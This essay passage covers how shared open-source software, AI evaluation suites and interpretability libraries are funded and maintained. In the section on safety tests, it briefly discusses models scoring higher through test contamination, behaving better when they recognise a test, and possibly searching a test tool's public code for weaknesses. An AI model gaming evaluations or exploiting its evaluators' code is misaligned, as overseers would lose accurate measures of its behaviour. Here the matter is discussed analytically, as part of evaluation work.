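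Open Source Collective holds and pays out money for projects that have no legal organisation of their own. In *Repurposing Stranded Funds in Support of Critical Open Source Infrastructure*, Nickolls (2026) reports that it has more than 2,600 member projects and handles over $20 million a year, which averages less than $8,000 per project. About 160 of the projects had become inactive while holding a total of about $27,000, or roughly $170 each. The Collective gave this money to the packages that such projects rely on. Nickolls notes that donors give much more support to the tools they use directly than to the tools those depend on.

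That bias follows from what sponsors get. GitHub's *4 trends shaping open source funding* advises maintainers to state clearly what a sponsor receives. Companies that sponsor the web server Caddy can get direct support and priority for features they want, while Vuetify, a set of ready-made parts for web pages, offers sponsors logo placement and priority support for up to $1,500 a month. These are Olson's selective incentives again, and they work for projects whose customers know them by name. A compression library deep inside other people's software has few such customers. Work on a sponsor's feature also takes time from general upkeep, as OpenSSL's developers had found with their contracts.

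Companies can partly correct for this by paying into a common fund and letting specialists choose the projects. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund works this way. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That would pay about 83 maintainers $150,000 each for one year. The money was meant partly to help maintainers deal with the flood of AI-generated bug reports, so companies whose products contributed to the problem were paying some of the cost.

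Pooling spares each company the work of finding and vetting projects, but a company can still benefit without contributing. Pooling also ties the money to whatever worried the donors at the time, which in 2026 was security. Slow, general repairs are harder to pay for from such a fund unless they also close a security hole. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pool that companies funded after Heartbleed, lasted about six years before the Linux Foundation replaced it.

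### Endowments for software

The Carnegie Institution's endowment paid for upkeep as well as new instruments, and Open Source Endowment, an American charity, is trying the same model for software. It launched with about $700,000 from more than 60 founding donors, including the creators of several well-known programs, and plans to spend about 5% a year.

The capital needed to support one maintainer is the maintainer's yearly cost divided by the share of the fund withdrawn each year. The sums below assume that a maintainer costs $150,000 a year, including benefits.

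| Withdrawn each year | Capital for one maintainer |
|---|---|
| 3% | $5 million |
| 4% | $3.75 million |
| 5% | $3 million |

At 5%, the $700,000 at launch yields $35,000 a year, or about twelve weeks of one maintainer's time. The founder's target is a $10 million fund, which would yield $500,000 a year. He would divide that into grants of $10,000 for 50 important projects. Each grant would pay for about three and a half weeks of work, enough for an overdue release but not for ongoing employment.

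The right withdrawal rate depends on how fast wages rise. If investments return 7% and maintainers' pay rises by 2% a year, the fund can withdraw 5% at the start and keep pace with the salary forever. If pay rises by 3%, it can withdraw only 4%, and each post needs another $750,000 of capital. A fund that loses 30% of its value has to cut its spending or draw down its capital, and averaging over several years only spreads out the cut, so the founder goes too far in saying that the model makes grants independent of market volatility.

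A permanent fund also costs more than necessary when the good won't be needed forever. On the same assumptions of 7% and 2%, a fund that pays one maintainer for 15 years and then closes needs only about $1.5 million, half as much as a permanent one. Few software libraries stay important for longer than that. The founder accepts that an endowment is a poor match for a single project, so his fund supports open source as a whole and can move its grants as software changes. This requires good judgement every year about which projects matter. People who give at least $1,000 a year can advise on grants and elect some of the directors. This gives donors a private benefit, but it may also favour the software they know.

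### Assurance contracts

The companies that relied on Ingress NGINX seem to have made no joint offer to save it. An assurance contract is one way to make such an offer, because people pledge money only if enough others do too, and pay nothing if the pledges fall short.

Suppose ten companies would each gain $20,000 from another year of maintenance, which costs $150,000. An organiser asks each for $16,000 and goes ahead only if all ten agree. No company can free ride, because its refusal would cancel the plan. If the other nine pledge, a company that joins them gains $4,000 after paying its share.

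But a company that expects somebody else to refuse neither gains nor loses by pledging, so it may not bother, and the plan can fail because everybody expects it to. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy that he called a dominant assurance contract. If the plan fails, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. With a bonus of $1,000, a company's choices look like this.

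| | All nine others pledge | At least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pledge, no bonus | $4,000 | 0 |
| Pledge, with bonus | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Each company is now better off pledging whatever the others do, so all ten should pledge and the organiser should never have to pay a bonus. She collects $160,000, spends $150,000 on maintenance and keeps $10,000. If one company refuses, she owes the other nine a total of $9,000. With these amounts, she breaks even if she succeeds slightly less than half the time.

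Requiring every company to join is risky, because the plan would fail if one company that gains only $10,000 refused. The organiser can set a lower threshold, such as eight out of ten, and a higher price if the companies' gains allow it. A company that expects eight others to pledge would then rather stay out and use the software for free. Tabarrok showed that the plan can still succeed. While pledges are short of the threshold, a company that hasn't pledged does better by joining, since it gets either the bonus or the maintenance. Pledges should therefore reach eight and stop, leaving two companies to free ride.

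Experiments support the basic idea. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes found in 1999 that promising to return people's money made groups more likely to reach a target, especially a high one. In 2021, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in laboratory crowdfunding and found that they raised the success rate by half or more. Paying the bonuses only to early pledgers worked just as well and cost less, and the scheme could pay for itself even counting the campaigns that failed.

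An organiser outside the laboratory has a harder job because she has to guess what the good is worth to each user, and she loses money if she guesses too high. Companies may also understate their gains to bargain for a lower price, which was Samuelson's original problem. And maintenance never ends, so the users would have to pledge again every year.

Some journals run a similar scheme every year, called Subscribe to Open. The publisher Annual Reviews asks libraries to renew their subscriptions, and if enough of them do, it makes that year's articles free for everyone. Otherwise, only subscribers can read them. By 2023 the scheme covered all 51 Annual Reviews journals. Libraries that pay don't need a bonus, because they get the journals either way. The publisher can make this offer because it still controls access to articles it hasn't yet released. Maintainers of open-source software can't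 restrict access to code they have already released, so they can only threaten to stop working on it.

### Quadratic funding

In ordinary matching, a sponsor adds a dollar to each dollar that donors give. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a different rule in 2019, in which the match depends mostly on how many people give. To find a project's total funding F, take the square root of each gift c, add up the roots and square the result:

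F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The square roots of one hundred $1 gifts add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000. Donors gave $100 of this, so the sponsor has to provide the other $9,900. A single $100 gift has a square root of 10, so the project receives $100, with no match from the sponsor.

This formula is used because it satisfies Samuelson's rule, at least on paper. When 100 people have given $1 each, an extra cent from one of them brings the project about a dollar. In general, an extra dollar from any donor brings in the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, divided by the square root of her own. She keeps giving until that extra funding is worth only a dollar to her. At that point, her benefit from one more dollar of funding equals her root's share of the sum. These shares add up to 1, so the donors' combined benefit from one more dollar of funding equals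 its cost.

The proof assumes that the sponsor will pay the full match under the formula and that donors don't care where that money comes from. Real sponsors set aside a fixed sum and scale the matches down to fit it. Suppose one library receives 100 gifts of $1 and another receives ten gifts of $10. The formula gives matches of $9,900 and $900. If the sponsor has only $1,080, the matches shrink to $990 and $90. An extra cent from one of the first library's donors now brings in about 11 cents instead of a dollar, so donors again have too little reason to give.

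Donors to software may not respond to the size of a match. Dean Karlan and John List wrote to 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit and offered to match the gifts of some of them. The offer raised 19% more money per letter, but promising two or three dollars for each dollar given did no better than promising one. If donors to software behave the same way, the formula will still steer the sponsor's money towards projects with many supporters, but it won't attract the gifts the theory predicts.

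Because the formula gives more money to projects with more donors, people can exploit it by inventing donors. Someone who splits a $100 gift among 100 fake accounts turns it into $10,000. Real donors can also collude. If ten friends each give $10 to a project that one of them runs, the project receives $1,000, and they can split the $900 match. Gitcoin, a website, has used the formula since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, mostly to projects connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has had to add identity checks, and has experimented with smaller matches for groups of donors who always support the same projects.

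Most of Gitcoin's matching money came from organisations and individuals who had profited from cryptocurrency. The formula divided the money but did nothing to make the sponsors contribute again. It also doesn't favour upkeep. A software library that many people rely on without knowing its name will attract few gifts, so it will receive little matching money under a rule that rewards the number of gifts.

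### The case for a European public fund

GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* argues that, even with schemes such as GitHub Sponsors, the money available to maintain open-source software is far less than the software is worth to the public. GitHub commissioned three European research organisations to study whether the European Union could copy Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which supported Log4j's maintainers. The agency spent more than €23 million on 60 projects in its first two years, or about €380,000 each. That is enough to employ people, and almost no private scheme for software can do that for more than a handful of projects.

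The study proposes a fund with at least €350 million from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Over seven years, that is €50 million a year, more than twice what passes through Open Source Collective. An endowment that withdraws 5% a year would need €1 billion to provide the same amount. Companies and national governments could also contribute to the fund. Maintainers could live anywhere and apply as individuals, companies or non-profits, and the application would be short. The fund would also seek out important projects, which would help those that donors overlook.

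GitHub has an interest in the outcome, since it hosts much of this software and its owner, Microsoft, uses a lot of it. Public money would pay for work that such companies now fund themselves or do without. The theory of crowding out suggests that some of them would then pay less, though the hope in the study is that public money will attract more from industry. Federal grants to American universities do seem to have attracted other money, but universities compete for donors in a way that small software libraries don't.

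Another objection is that Europeans would be paying for software that the whole world uses. This is the same situation as Olson's large member and its free riders, with countries in place of companies. The EU could still gain enough to justify paying the whole cost. GitHub quotes an estimate that open source adds at least €65 billion a year to the EU's economy, but that figure covers all open-source software, most of which would exist without the fund. The case for the fund depends on how much additional maintenance the €50 million would buy and how many failures like Log4j it would prevent.

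The founder of Open Source Endowment objects that governments change their priorities after elections and that maintenance is hard to explain to voters. The study's proposed remedy is to make the fund politically independent, so that it wouldn't have to follow technology fashions. But under the proposal, the fund must also serve the EU's strategic goals, such as competitiveness and security, to justify its budget. An agency that has to show results for those goals may find it awkward to support a dull library that just needs to keep working.

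A seven-year budget would still last longer than most of the grants that support arXiv or pay for open-source security, but it would not guarantee funding after that. NSF supported TAIR for about fourteen years and stopped while biologists were still using it every day. TAIR survived because its staff could start charging for access, which a maintainer whose code is already open could not do.

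## Do shared AI evaluation suites fit these patterns?

Evaluation suites fall between a database like TAIR, whose owner can restrict access, and code that is already open. The software that runs the tests is usually open, but some of the questions have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Three layers, three types of good

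A shared evaluation can have three layers. The first is the framework, the software that gives a model its task and any tools it needs, records what it does and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a widely used framework, Inspect, in May 2024. The second layer is a collection of tests written for a framework. Inspect Evals, a collection for Inspect, is run by a separate team. The third layer, which only some tests have, is a set of secret questions. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024 and has published only a few samples from it.

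| Layer | Can the owner keep people out? | Does use leave less for others? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | No, once it has an open licence | No | Public good |
| Published tests | No | Yes, if developers train on them | Public good that can become a common-pool good |
| Secret questions | Yes | A little, each time a company's model sees them | Club good |

Any number of laboratories can run a published test without spoiling it. But if a company trains a model on the questions, the model's score may rise without any matching gain in ability, and the test becomes less useful to everyone. Researchers call this contamination. It is often accidental because companies collect training text from all over the internet. A published test can therefore be depleted, like a fish stock. A company that trains on it gets a better score for itself and shares the damage with every other user.

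Keeping test questions secret slows contamination but doesn't stop it. To test a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's computers, so each use makes the questions a little less secret.

### Inspect Evals

J.J. Allaire, who had worked on the open-source programs RStudio and Quarto, created Inspect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) says Inspect is meant to give researchers, safety organisations, governments and AI companies a common technical base. On 13 November 2024 AISI announced Inspect Evals, which it had developed with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left outsiders unable to check the results.

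Adding a test to the shared collection takes a lot of checking. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors ran a leading model on each new version and compared its score with the original result. If the two differed by more than 5%, someone had to find out why. Often the test's authors had not published the exact settings they used. Full runs were expensive, so contributors often ran only a random sample, limited to a cost of $100 or to 10% to 20% of the questions.

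Small samples make these checks unreliable. Suppose a test has 500 questions, a model gets half of them right, and a contributor runs 100 of them. Even if she copied the test perfectly, her score will differ from the full score by more than 5 percentage points about one time in five. When that happens, she has to look for a fault that doesn't exist or pay for a longer run.

Volunteers did much of the copying, in groups of five to ten engineers that each worked for five weeks under one project manager. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

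By autumn 2025, maintenance needed more staff than the contract funded. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund 3.0 full-time posts, up from 1.5, but received a contract worth £53,000 for September to November, enough for 1.2 posts. AISI's own budget was tight, and the contract price now had to include value-added tax, so part of the money went back to the Treasury. Arcadia asked donors on Manifund for a $50,000 bridge grant to keep the project going until it found longer-term support. This would bring the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three posts. At that rate, a fully staffed team would cost around £360,000 a year.

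Several Manifund regrantors, who are each given a budget to donate as they see fit, met the request. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder ought to support the project with hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over. Arcadia already had a large funder for other work. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records a grant of £1,256,600 for an office, local groups and projects to build up the AI safety community. Arcadia valued all its work on Inspect Evals up to that autumn at about £110,000.

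The British state founded Inspect Evals, and its employees wrote the framework. Its contract paid for most of the upkeep, and its researchers used the tests in their work. The suite is therefore a poor example of a shared good that survived without state provision, although private donors filled a gap. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, based its own version of a hacking test on the public code, so it used for free what British taxpayers had funded. In Olson's terms, AISI was the large member, yet it paid for less upkeep than its own researchers needed. Six of them responded to Arcadia's request for feedback, and users complained that they had to check the tests themselves before trusting them.

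Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has required authors to keep new evaluations in their own repositories and send the project a short file listing their location. The project's *About the Register* explains that the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations in one software package, and that maintaining their quality and compatibility was no longer sustainable. Each evaluation relies on other software, sometimes on a particular version of it, and 120 evaluations make 7,140 pairs that could conflict. Users now install each new evaluation separately, so a change to one can't break another. The older evaluations remain in the main package.

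The register also lowers the standard for entry. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, and their results are only shown to users. This helps the collection grow but leaves upkeep to the test authors, who have too little reason to do it, as Arcadia had told donors a few months earlier. Users may find more tests in the register but have to check more of them themselves.

Generality Labs, another London non-profit, has since taken over maintenance of the main package, according to the project's front page in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). It accepts code changes only from people it has approved, but others can report faults and upload records of their test runs. Like the projects that have shut out AI-written changes, it has kept the code open to users while limiting demands on the maintainers' time. The front page lists AISI, Arcadia and the Vector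 Institute as early contributors but gives no current source of funding.

### The framework that volunteers wrote

An evaluation framework can start without a government. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord, and by 2021 they had published the Language Model Evaluation Harness, about three years before Inspect. The group became a non-profit in 2023 with money from companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the harness to rank open models on a public leaderboard, so it had its own reason to want the tool maintained.

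In 2023 the leaderboard led users to notice that one of Meta's models scored about 49% on a well-known test of general knowledge when run with the harness, but about 64% with the test authors' own code. The two programs used the same questions but determined the model's answers differently. EleutherAI's developers changed the harness to match. Having many users helped here, as Goeree, Holt and Smith's experiment on volunteering would suggest.

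The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly added paid engineering for harder tests. The early harness mainly gave models questions to answer. Newer tests let a model act on a computer for hours, which requires a secure, closed-off environment called a sandbox. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and AISI lists add-ons from other organisations and individuals.

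This is close to the usual open-source pattern, including its reliance on underpaid individuals. Anthony Duong contributed 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects over seven months. Hobbhahn gave him two grants of $10,000 from his Manifund budget, and Duong worked the other five months unpaid. He had estimated his industry salary at about $15,000 a month, so he gave up about $75,000 over those five months. One of his stated goals was to build his career, as Lerner and Tirole would expect.

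### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

AI companies also create shared evaluation tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which is built on Inspect. Petri tests AI models for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them to do harm. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and one AI model, the auditor, acts it out in conversation with the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation.

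Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial on 14 models in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. Anthropic took care over this result, using five models from three companies as both auditors and judges in all 25 combinations, and it reported slight evidence that some judges scored models from their own company more favourably. But a sceptical reader could object that Anthropic wrote the test, chose the situations and made one of the two top-ranked models.

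In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founders include Allaire, the creator of Inspect. The code had been open from the beginning, so the handover only changed who controlled the project. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that others would accept the results as neutral. It compared the move to giving the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

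That comparison leaves out funding. The Linux Foundation has corporate members who pay annual fees, while Meridian is a small specialist organisation, and Anthropic did not say who would pay for Petri's upkeep. The state is also involved, through AISI. Petri's documentation, quoted in the forum essay *automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*, describes the tool as a collaboration between Meridian and AISI's red team, the staff who look for weaknesses in AI models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it will benefit from Meridian's improvements whether or not it contributes.

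Giving away a safety test still makes sense for a company. Passing the test is worth more if outsiders believe the result, and they are more likely to believe it if the company doesn't control the test. Merck likewise gained from paying for gene data it did not control. But a company that gives a test away to gain credibility has less reason to pay for its upkeep, because large payments would renew doubts about the test's independence.

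### Why tests wear out

The Palomar telescope was the largest in the world for more than 25 years, while Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was a useful test for about 14 months. When Epoch launched Tier 4 with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

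Evaluation tests saturate, meaning that they lose their purpose as models improve, even if they are maintained and nobody cheats. Ordinary software has no real equivalent. A library that encrypts web traffic may need repairs for decades, but its users still want it to do the same job. A test that cost $700,000 to create and was useful for 14 months would cost $50,000 a month before upkeep, and a replacement would have to be ready when it stopped being useful. An endowment for a single test would make little sense, though one could support an organisation that keeps writing new tests.

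Tests also contain errors, which are hard to find. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. When the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Only someone who understands the mathematics can find such an error. Keeping the problems secret protects the test from contamination, but it also delays the discovery of errors because most of the people who could find them never see the problems.

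Publication brings more readers, but it didn't save SWE-bench Verified. Researchers at Princeton created the original SWE-bench in 2023 from real faults in open-source projects, including Astropy, the library that volunteer astronomers maintain. A model has to repair each fault, and automated tests check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to review the problems and published 500 that had passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

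In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, mostly ones that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. That is 16% of the whole set if the other 362 had no faulty checks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Both the bugs and their repairs had been on public websites for years. OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

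OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that one too in 2026. Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, had tried to prevent contamination by taking some problems from private code and others from projects under strict licences such as the GPL. These licences were designed to keep software open, and Scale AI hoped they would also discourage AI companies from training on the code. This protects the test only if developers respect the licences.

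These audits were a kind of upkeep, and OpenAI, one of the companies under test, paid for them. It had good reason to, because it needs accurate measures of its own models. But it also competes on the published scores, so other researchers have reason to check which faults it looks for. They can do that for SWE-bench Verified because its problems are public.

Other companies have started to pay for tests. In 2026, Snorkel AI committed $3 million to open tests and datasets (Snorkel AI, 2026). It supports projects including a new release of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The release corrected 28 tasks and introduced continuous checks. Like the drug companies that paid for gene data, Snorkel earns its money from something else, in this case selling training data to AI companies. A hard new test shows those companies what data they lack. *Advancing Open Source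 AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has given grants to SWE-bench and to the ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests.

### When the tested company pays

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December 2024, six weeks after releasing the benchmark. That same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved under 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying.

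Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier, and he wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI.

A secret set of this kind is a better safeguard than a promise, because a model trained on the problems its company could see should do noticeably worse on the ones it could not. But this set had only about 50 problems, so a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. It could expose large-scale cheating but would probably miss a small advantage. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI's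 own test had probably used more computing power, so the lower score did not show that OpenAI had cheated.

The strongest reason for taking the money is that few others were offering it. Professional mathematicians had to write hundreds of original problems, and the companies building the models had the most to gain from a hard test. Epoch also argues that work for companies can support public research. Epoch AI's *Funders* states that Epoch aims to charge companies at least what consultants would, spends any profit mainly on public research, and seeks full editorial control over what it publishes. Epoch now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. The same page lists a FrontierMath data audit among Epoch's work with OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI is still involved, but its involvement is now public.

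A company that pays for a test can influence what the test covers without seeing any of the questions. Seeing the questions gives a company an advantage over its rivals even if it never trains on them, because its engineers know what kinds of problem to work on. Disclosure lets readers allow for a funder's influence on coverage, but it does much less about the advantage of seeing the questions.

By October 2026, the same question had become urgent for whole organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators or how much to let them see.

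A common fund could separate each company from the people who test it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes grants of more than $5 million to 11 organisations, including Apollo Research. Such a fund still depends on the industry as a whole. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, hopes that insurers will demand independent checks before they cover companies that rely on AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute he founded to promote such audits had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

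### One foundation or many donors

Evaluators who refuse company money often depend on a few rich donors. Epoch publishes a list of gifts of $70,000 or more, and the stated amounts total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%, nearly half of it in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The list omits contract income, so the foundation's share of Epoch's total income must be somewhat lower.

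Large gifts pay for several years of work at once and spare the staff much fundraising. Coefficient Giving has also paid for upkeep, including a $70,000 grant in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. But it could withdraw, as the Rockefeller Foundation did from molecular biology. Epoch's other listed donors would then have to give more than twenty times as much as they do now to replace its funding.

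METR's money comes from more sources. Its first very large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, in which wealthy donors and foundations choose projects together. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts METR's share at about $17 million. METR now lists more than a dozen donors and funds, including AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office, so it too has some public money.

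METR accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a large amount of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. This is a weaker tie than a salary, but a company could still cut off the access, and METR can't do much testing without it.

Philanthropic money also has some ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who has given to Epoch, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation has funded both Epoch and METR, also invested. Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and chip companies' shares. These ties don't show that anyone has distorted a result, but they do mean that a donor list with no AI companies is only partial evidence of independence.

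METR's share of the Audacious Project money would pay for the fully staffed Inspect Evals team for about 35 years at 2025 costs. METR does far more than run other people's tests, so its budget should be larger. But donors seem much more willing to fund an organisation that publishes findings under its own name than shared tools that many organisations use to produce theirs. Rich patrons similarly preferred founding observatories to paying for the work inside them.

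### Chatbot Arena becomes a company

Chatbot Arena instead began selling a service. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as a website where anyone could type a question and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site ranks the models from these votes, much as chess players are rated from game results. Because visitors ask new questions every day, companies can't train on a fixed list of answers. Voters also get free use of expensive models, a private benefit that helps explain why people cast millions of votes without being paid.

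At first the project relied on grants, gifts and free access to models. In April 2025 its founders announced that they would turn it into a company, which raised $100 million the next month and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment office co-led both rounds, so a public university invested in a company that had started on its own campus. The company earns money by selling detailed evaluations based on voters' judgements, and its customers include AI developers. It keeps the ranking free to attract those voters.

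This solves the shortage of money better than anything Inspect Evals has tried, but the companies being ranked are now also the customers. Even before the change, critics thought the ranking favoured large companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

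The advantage comes from luck as well as choice. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The Arena's team disputed several of the paper's figures and replied that any developer could submit multiple versions. That reply addresses unequal treatment more than the inflated scores, and small developers can rarely afford to build 27 versions.

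### Should safety tests be open?

Open tests let researchers repeat each other's work and find mistakes. They also give students and small groups the same tools that large companies have. Inspect and Petri probably spread as widely as they did because nobody needed permission to use them. A government institute that publishes its framework also lets the companies it tests see how it reaches its results, which makes a bad score harder to dismiss.

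The risks of openness depend on which layer is published. Publishing a framework gives away little, since it contains no answers. Publishing the questions can cause contamination, and a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, proposes asking whether you would mind if AI companies trained on the test. He might mind if the test covered advanced mathematics, because training on it could speed up the models' progress. He thinks training on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty might even be welcome.

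Even an open framework may become a problem as models improve. The essay on Petri, by a newcomer to the field, suggests that a model under test could search the public code for weaknesses, so parts of the tool might have to be closed. The author concedes that closing them would be a real loss, because openness is a large part of why the tool spread. Closing them would also prevent outsiders from finding those weaknesses first.

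Petri avoids a fixed answer key by having the auditor improvise each conversation, but a model may still recognise the style of the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new situations and changes meant to make the test harder to recognise. Version 3.0 can test the model with the same instructions and software it would have in real use. These improvements are also public, so a company could train a model to recognise them, and somebody will have to keep revising the test.

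The most practical compromise is an open framework with secret questions for the tests that most need protection. Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to do this. Owners of secret tests set different rules for access, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals have had trouble getting results on such tests. Abbas and colleagues propose one central, trusted protocol for keeping test sets secret and giving researchers access. If that meant keeping many tests in one place, they would be expensive to secure, and a single leak could spoil them all.

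A secret test could also become public once it is saturated, as the Webb telescope's data does after a delay. Contamination could then do little further harm, and outsiders could check every answer. This would work for most mathematics and coding tests, but not for questions about weapons, which stay dangerous even after every model can answer them.

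## Do shared interpretability libraries fit these patterns?

An interpretability library contains no test answers that a company could train a model on, so nobody needs to keep any of it secret. In this respect it is more like ordinary open-source software than an evaluation suite is. But it has to work with the internals of other people's models, and companies keep changing how they build those models.

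Interpretability libraries let researchers record and replace a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each word. For example, a researcher gives GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the bag to", and the model predicts "Mary". She then changes the second "John" to "Mary", and the prediction becomes "John". The library records the activations during this second run. She runs the first sentence again, but replaces one layer's activations at the second "John" with the recorded ones. If the prediction switches from "Mary" to "John", those activations carried the information about who gave the bag. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the swap works in the early layers and stops working about two-thirds of the way through, because by then the model has copied the information to the end of the sentence.

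With TransformerLens, this takes a few lines of code. The researcher would otherwise have to find where GPT-2's code computes each number, and then do the same for the next model, whose programmers arranged and named the parts differently.

### How TransformerLens changed hands

According to TransformerLens's front page, Nanda borrowed its main ideas from Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's researchers had built for their own use. Anthropic published a description of Garcon in 2021 but did not release the tool. By releasing his own version in 2022, Nanda turned something that only one company's staff could use into a public good.

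People funded to do research did some of the library's early upkeep. Joseph Bloom, listed as the second author in the library's citation, received $50,000 for six months in 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported many independent AI safety researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, record that the grant was for research on decision transformers, a type of model that learns to choose actions. Any work Bloom did on the library was therefore a by-product of the research the fund was paying for.

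In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over as main maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes his first month of part-time work, when he and other contributors cleared every proposed change awaiting a reply. They merged about 30 changes from around 20 people. Many had been waiting for quite some time, so the project had people willing to write changes but too few to check them.

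Meyer hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year. In 2025 he asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to pay for two months of his own work, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered Meyer for the rest of the year. If more than 500 public repositories depended on the library, as a supporter wrote, Meyer's two months came to at most $20 per repository, and the full goal to at most $60. The number of repositories is a rough measure of use, because it probably includes course exercises and abandoned experiments.

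Meyer also asked for only $5,000 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund usually offered about 70% of what a person would earn in industry. When Anthony Duong was working on Inspect, he estimated that he could earn $15,000 a month in industry. If Meyer could have earned the same, the fund's usual rate would have given him about $10,500 a month.

Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months from his Manifund budget. He declared a conflict of interest, because several of his own projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported on Manifund that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, though he didn't name the source.

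Then Meyer needed to step back. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that he had worked with Meyer in a previous job, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became the main maintainer in February 2026. Version 3.0 came out on 17 April. Larson thanks Meyer for most of its design but doesn't mention how his own work is paid for.

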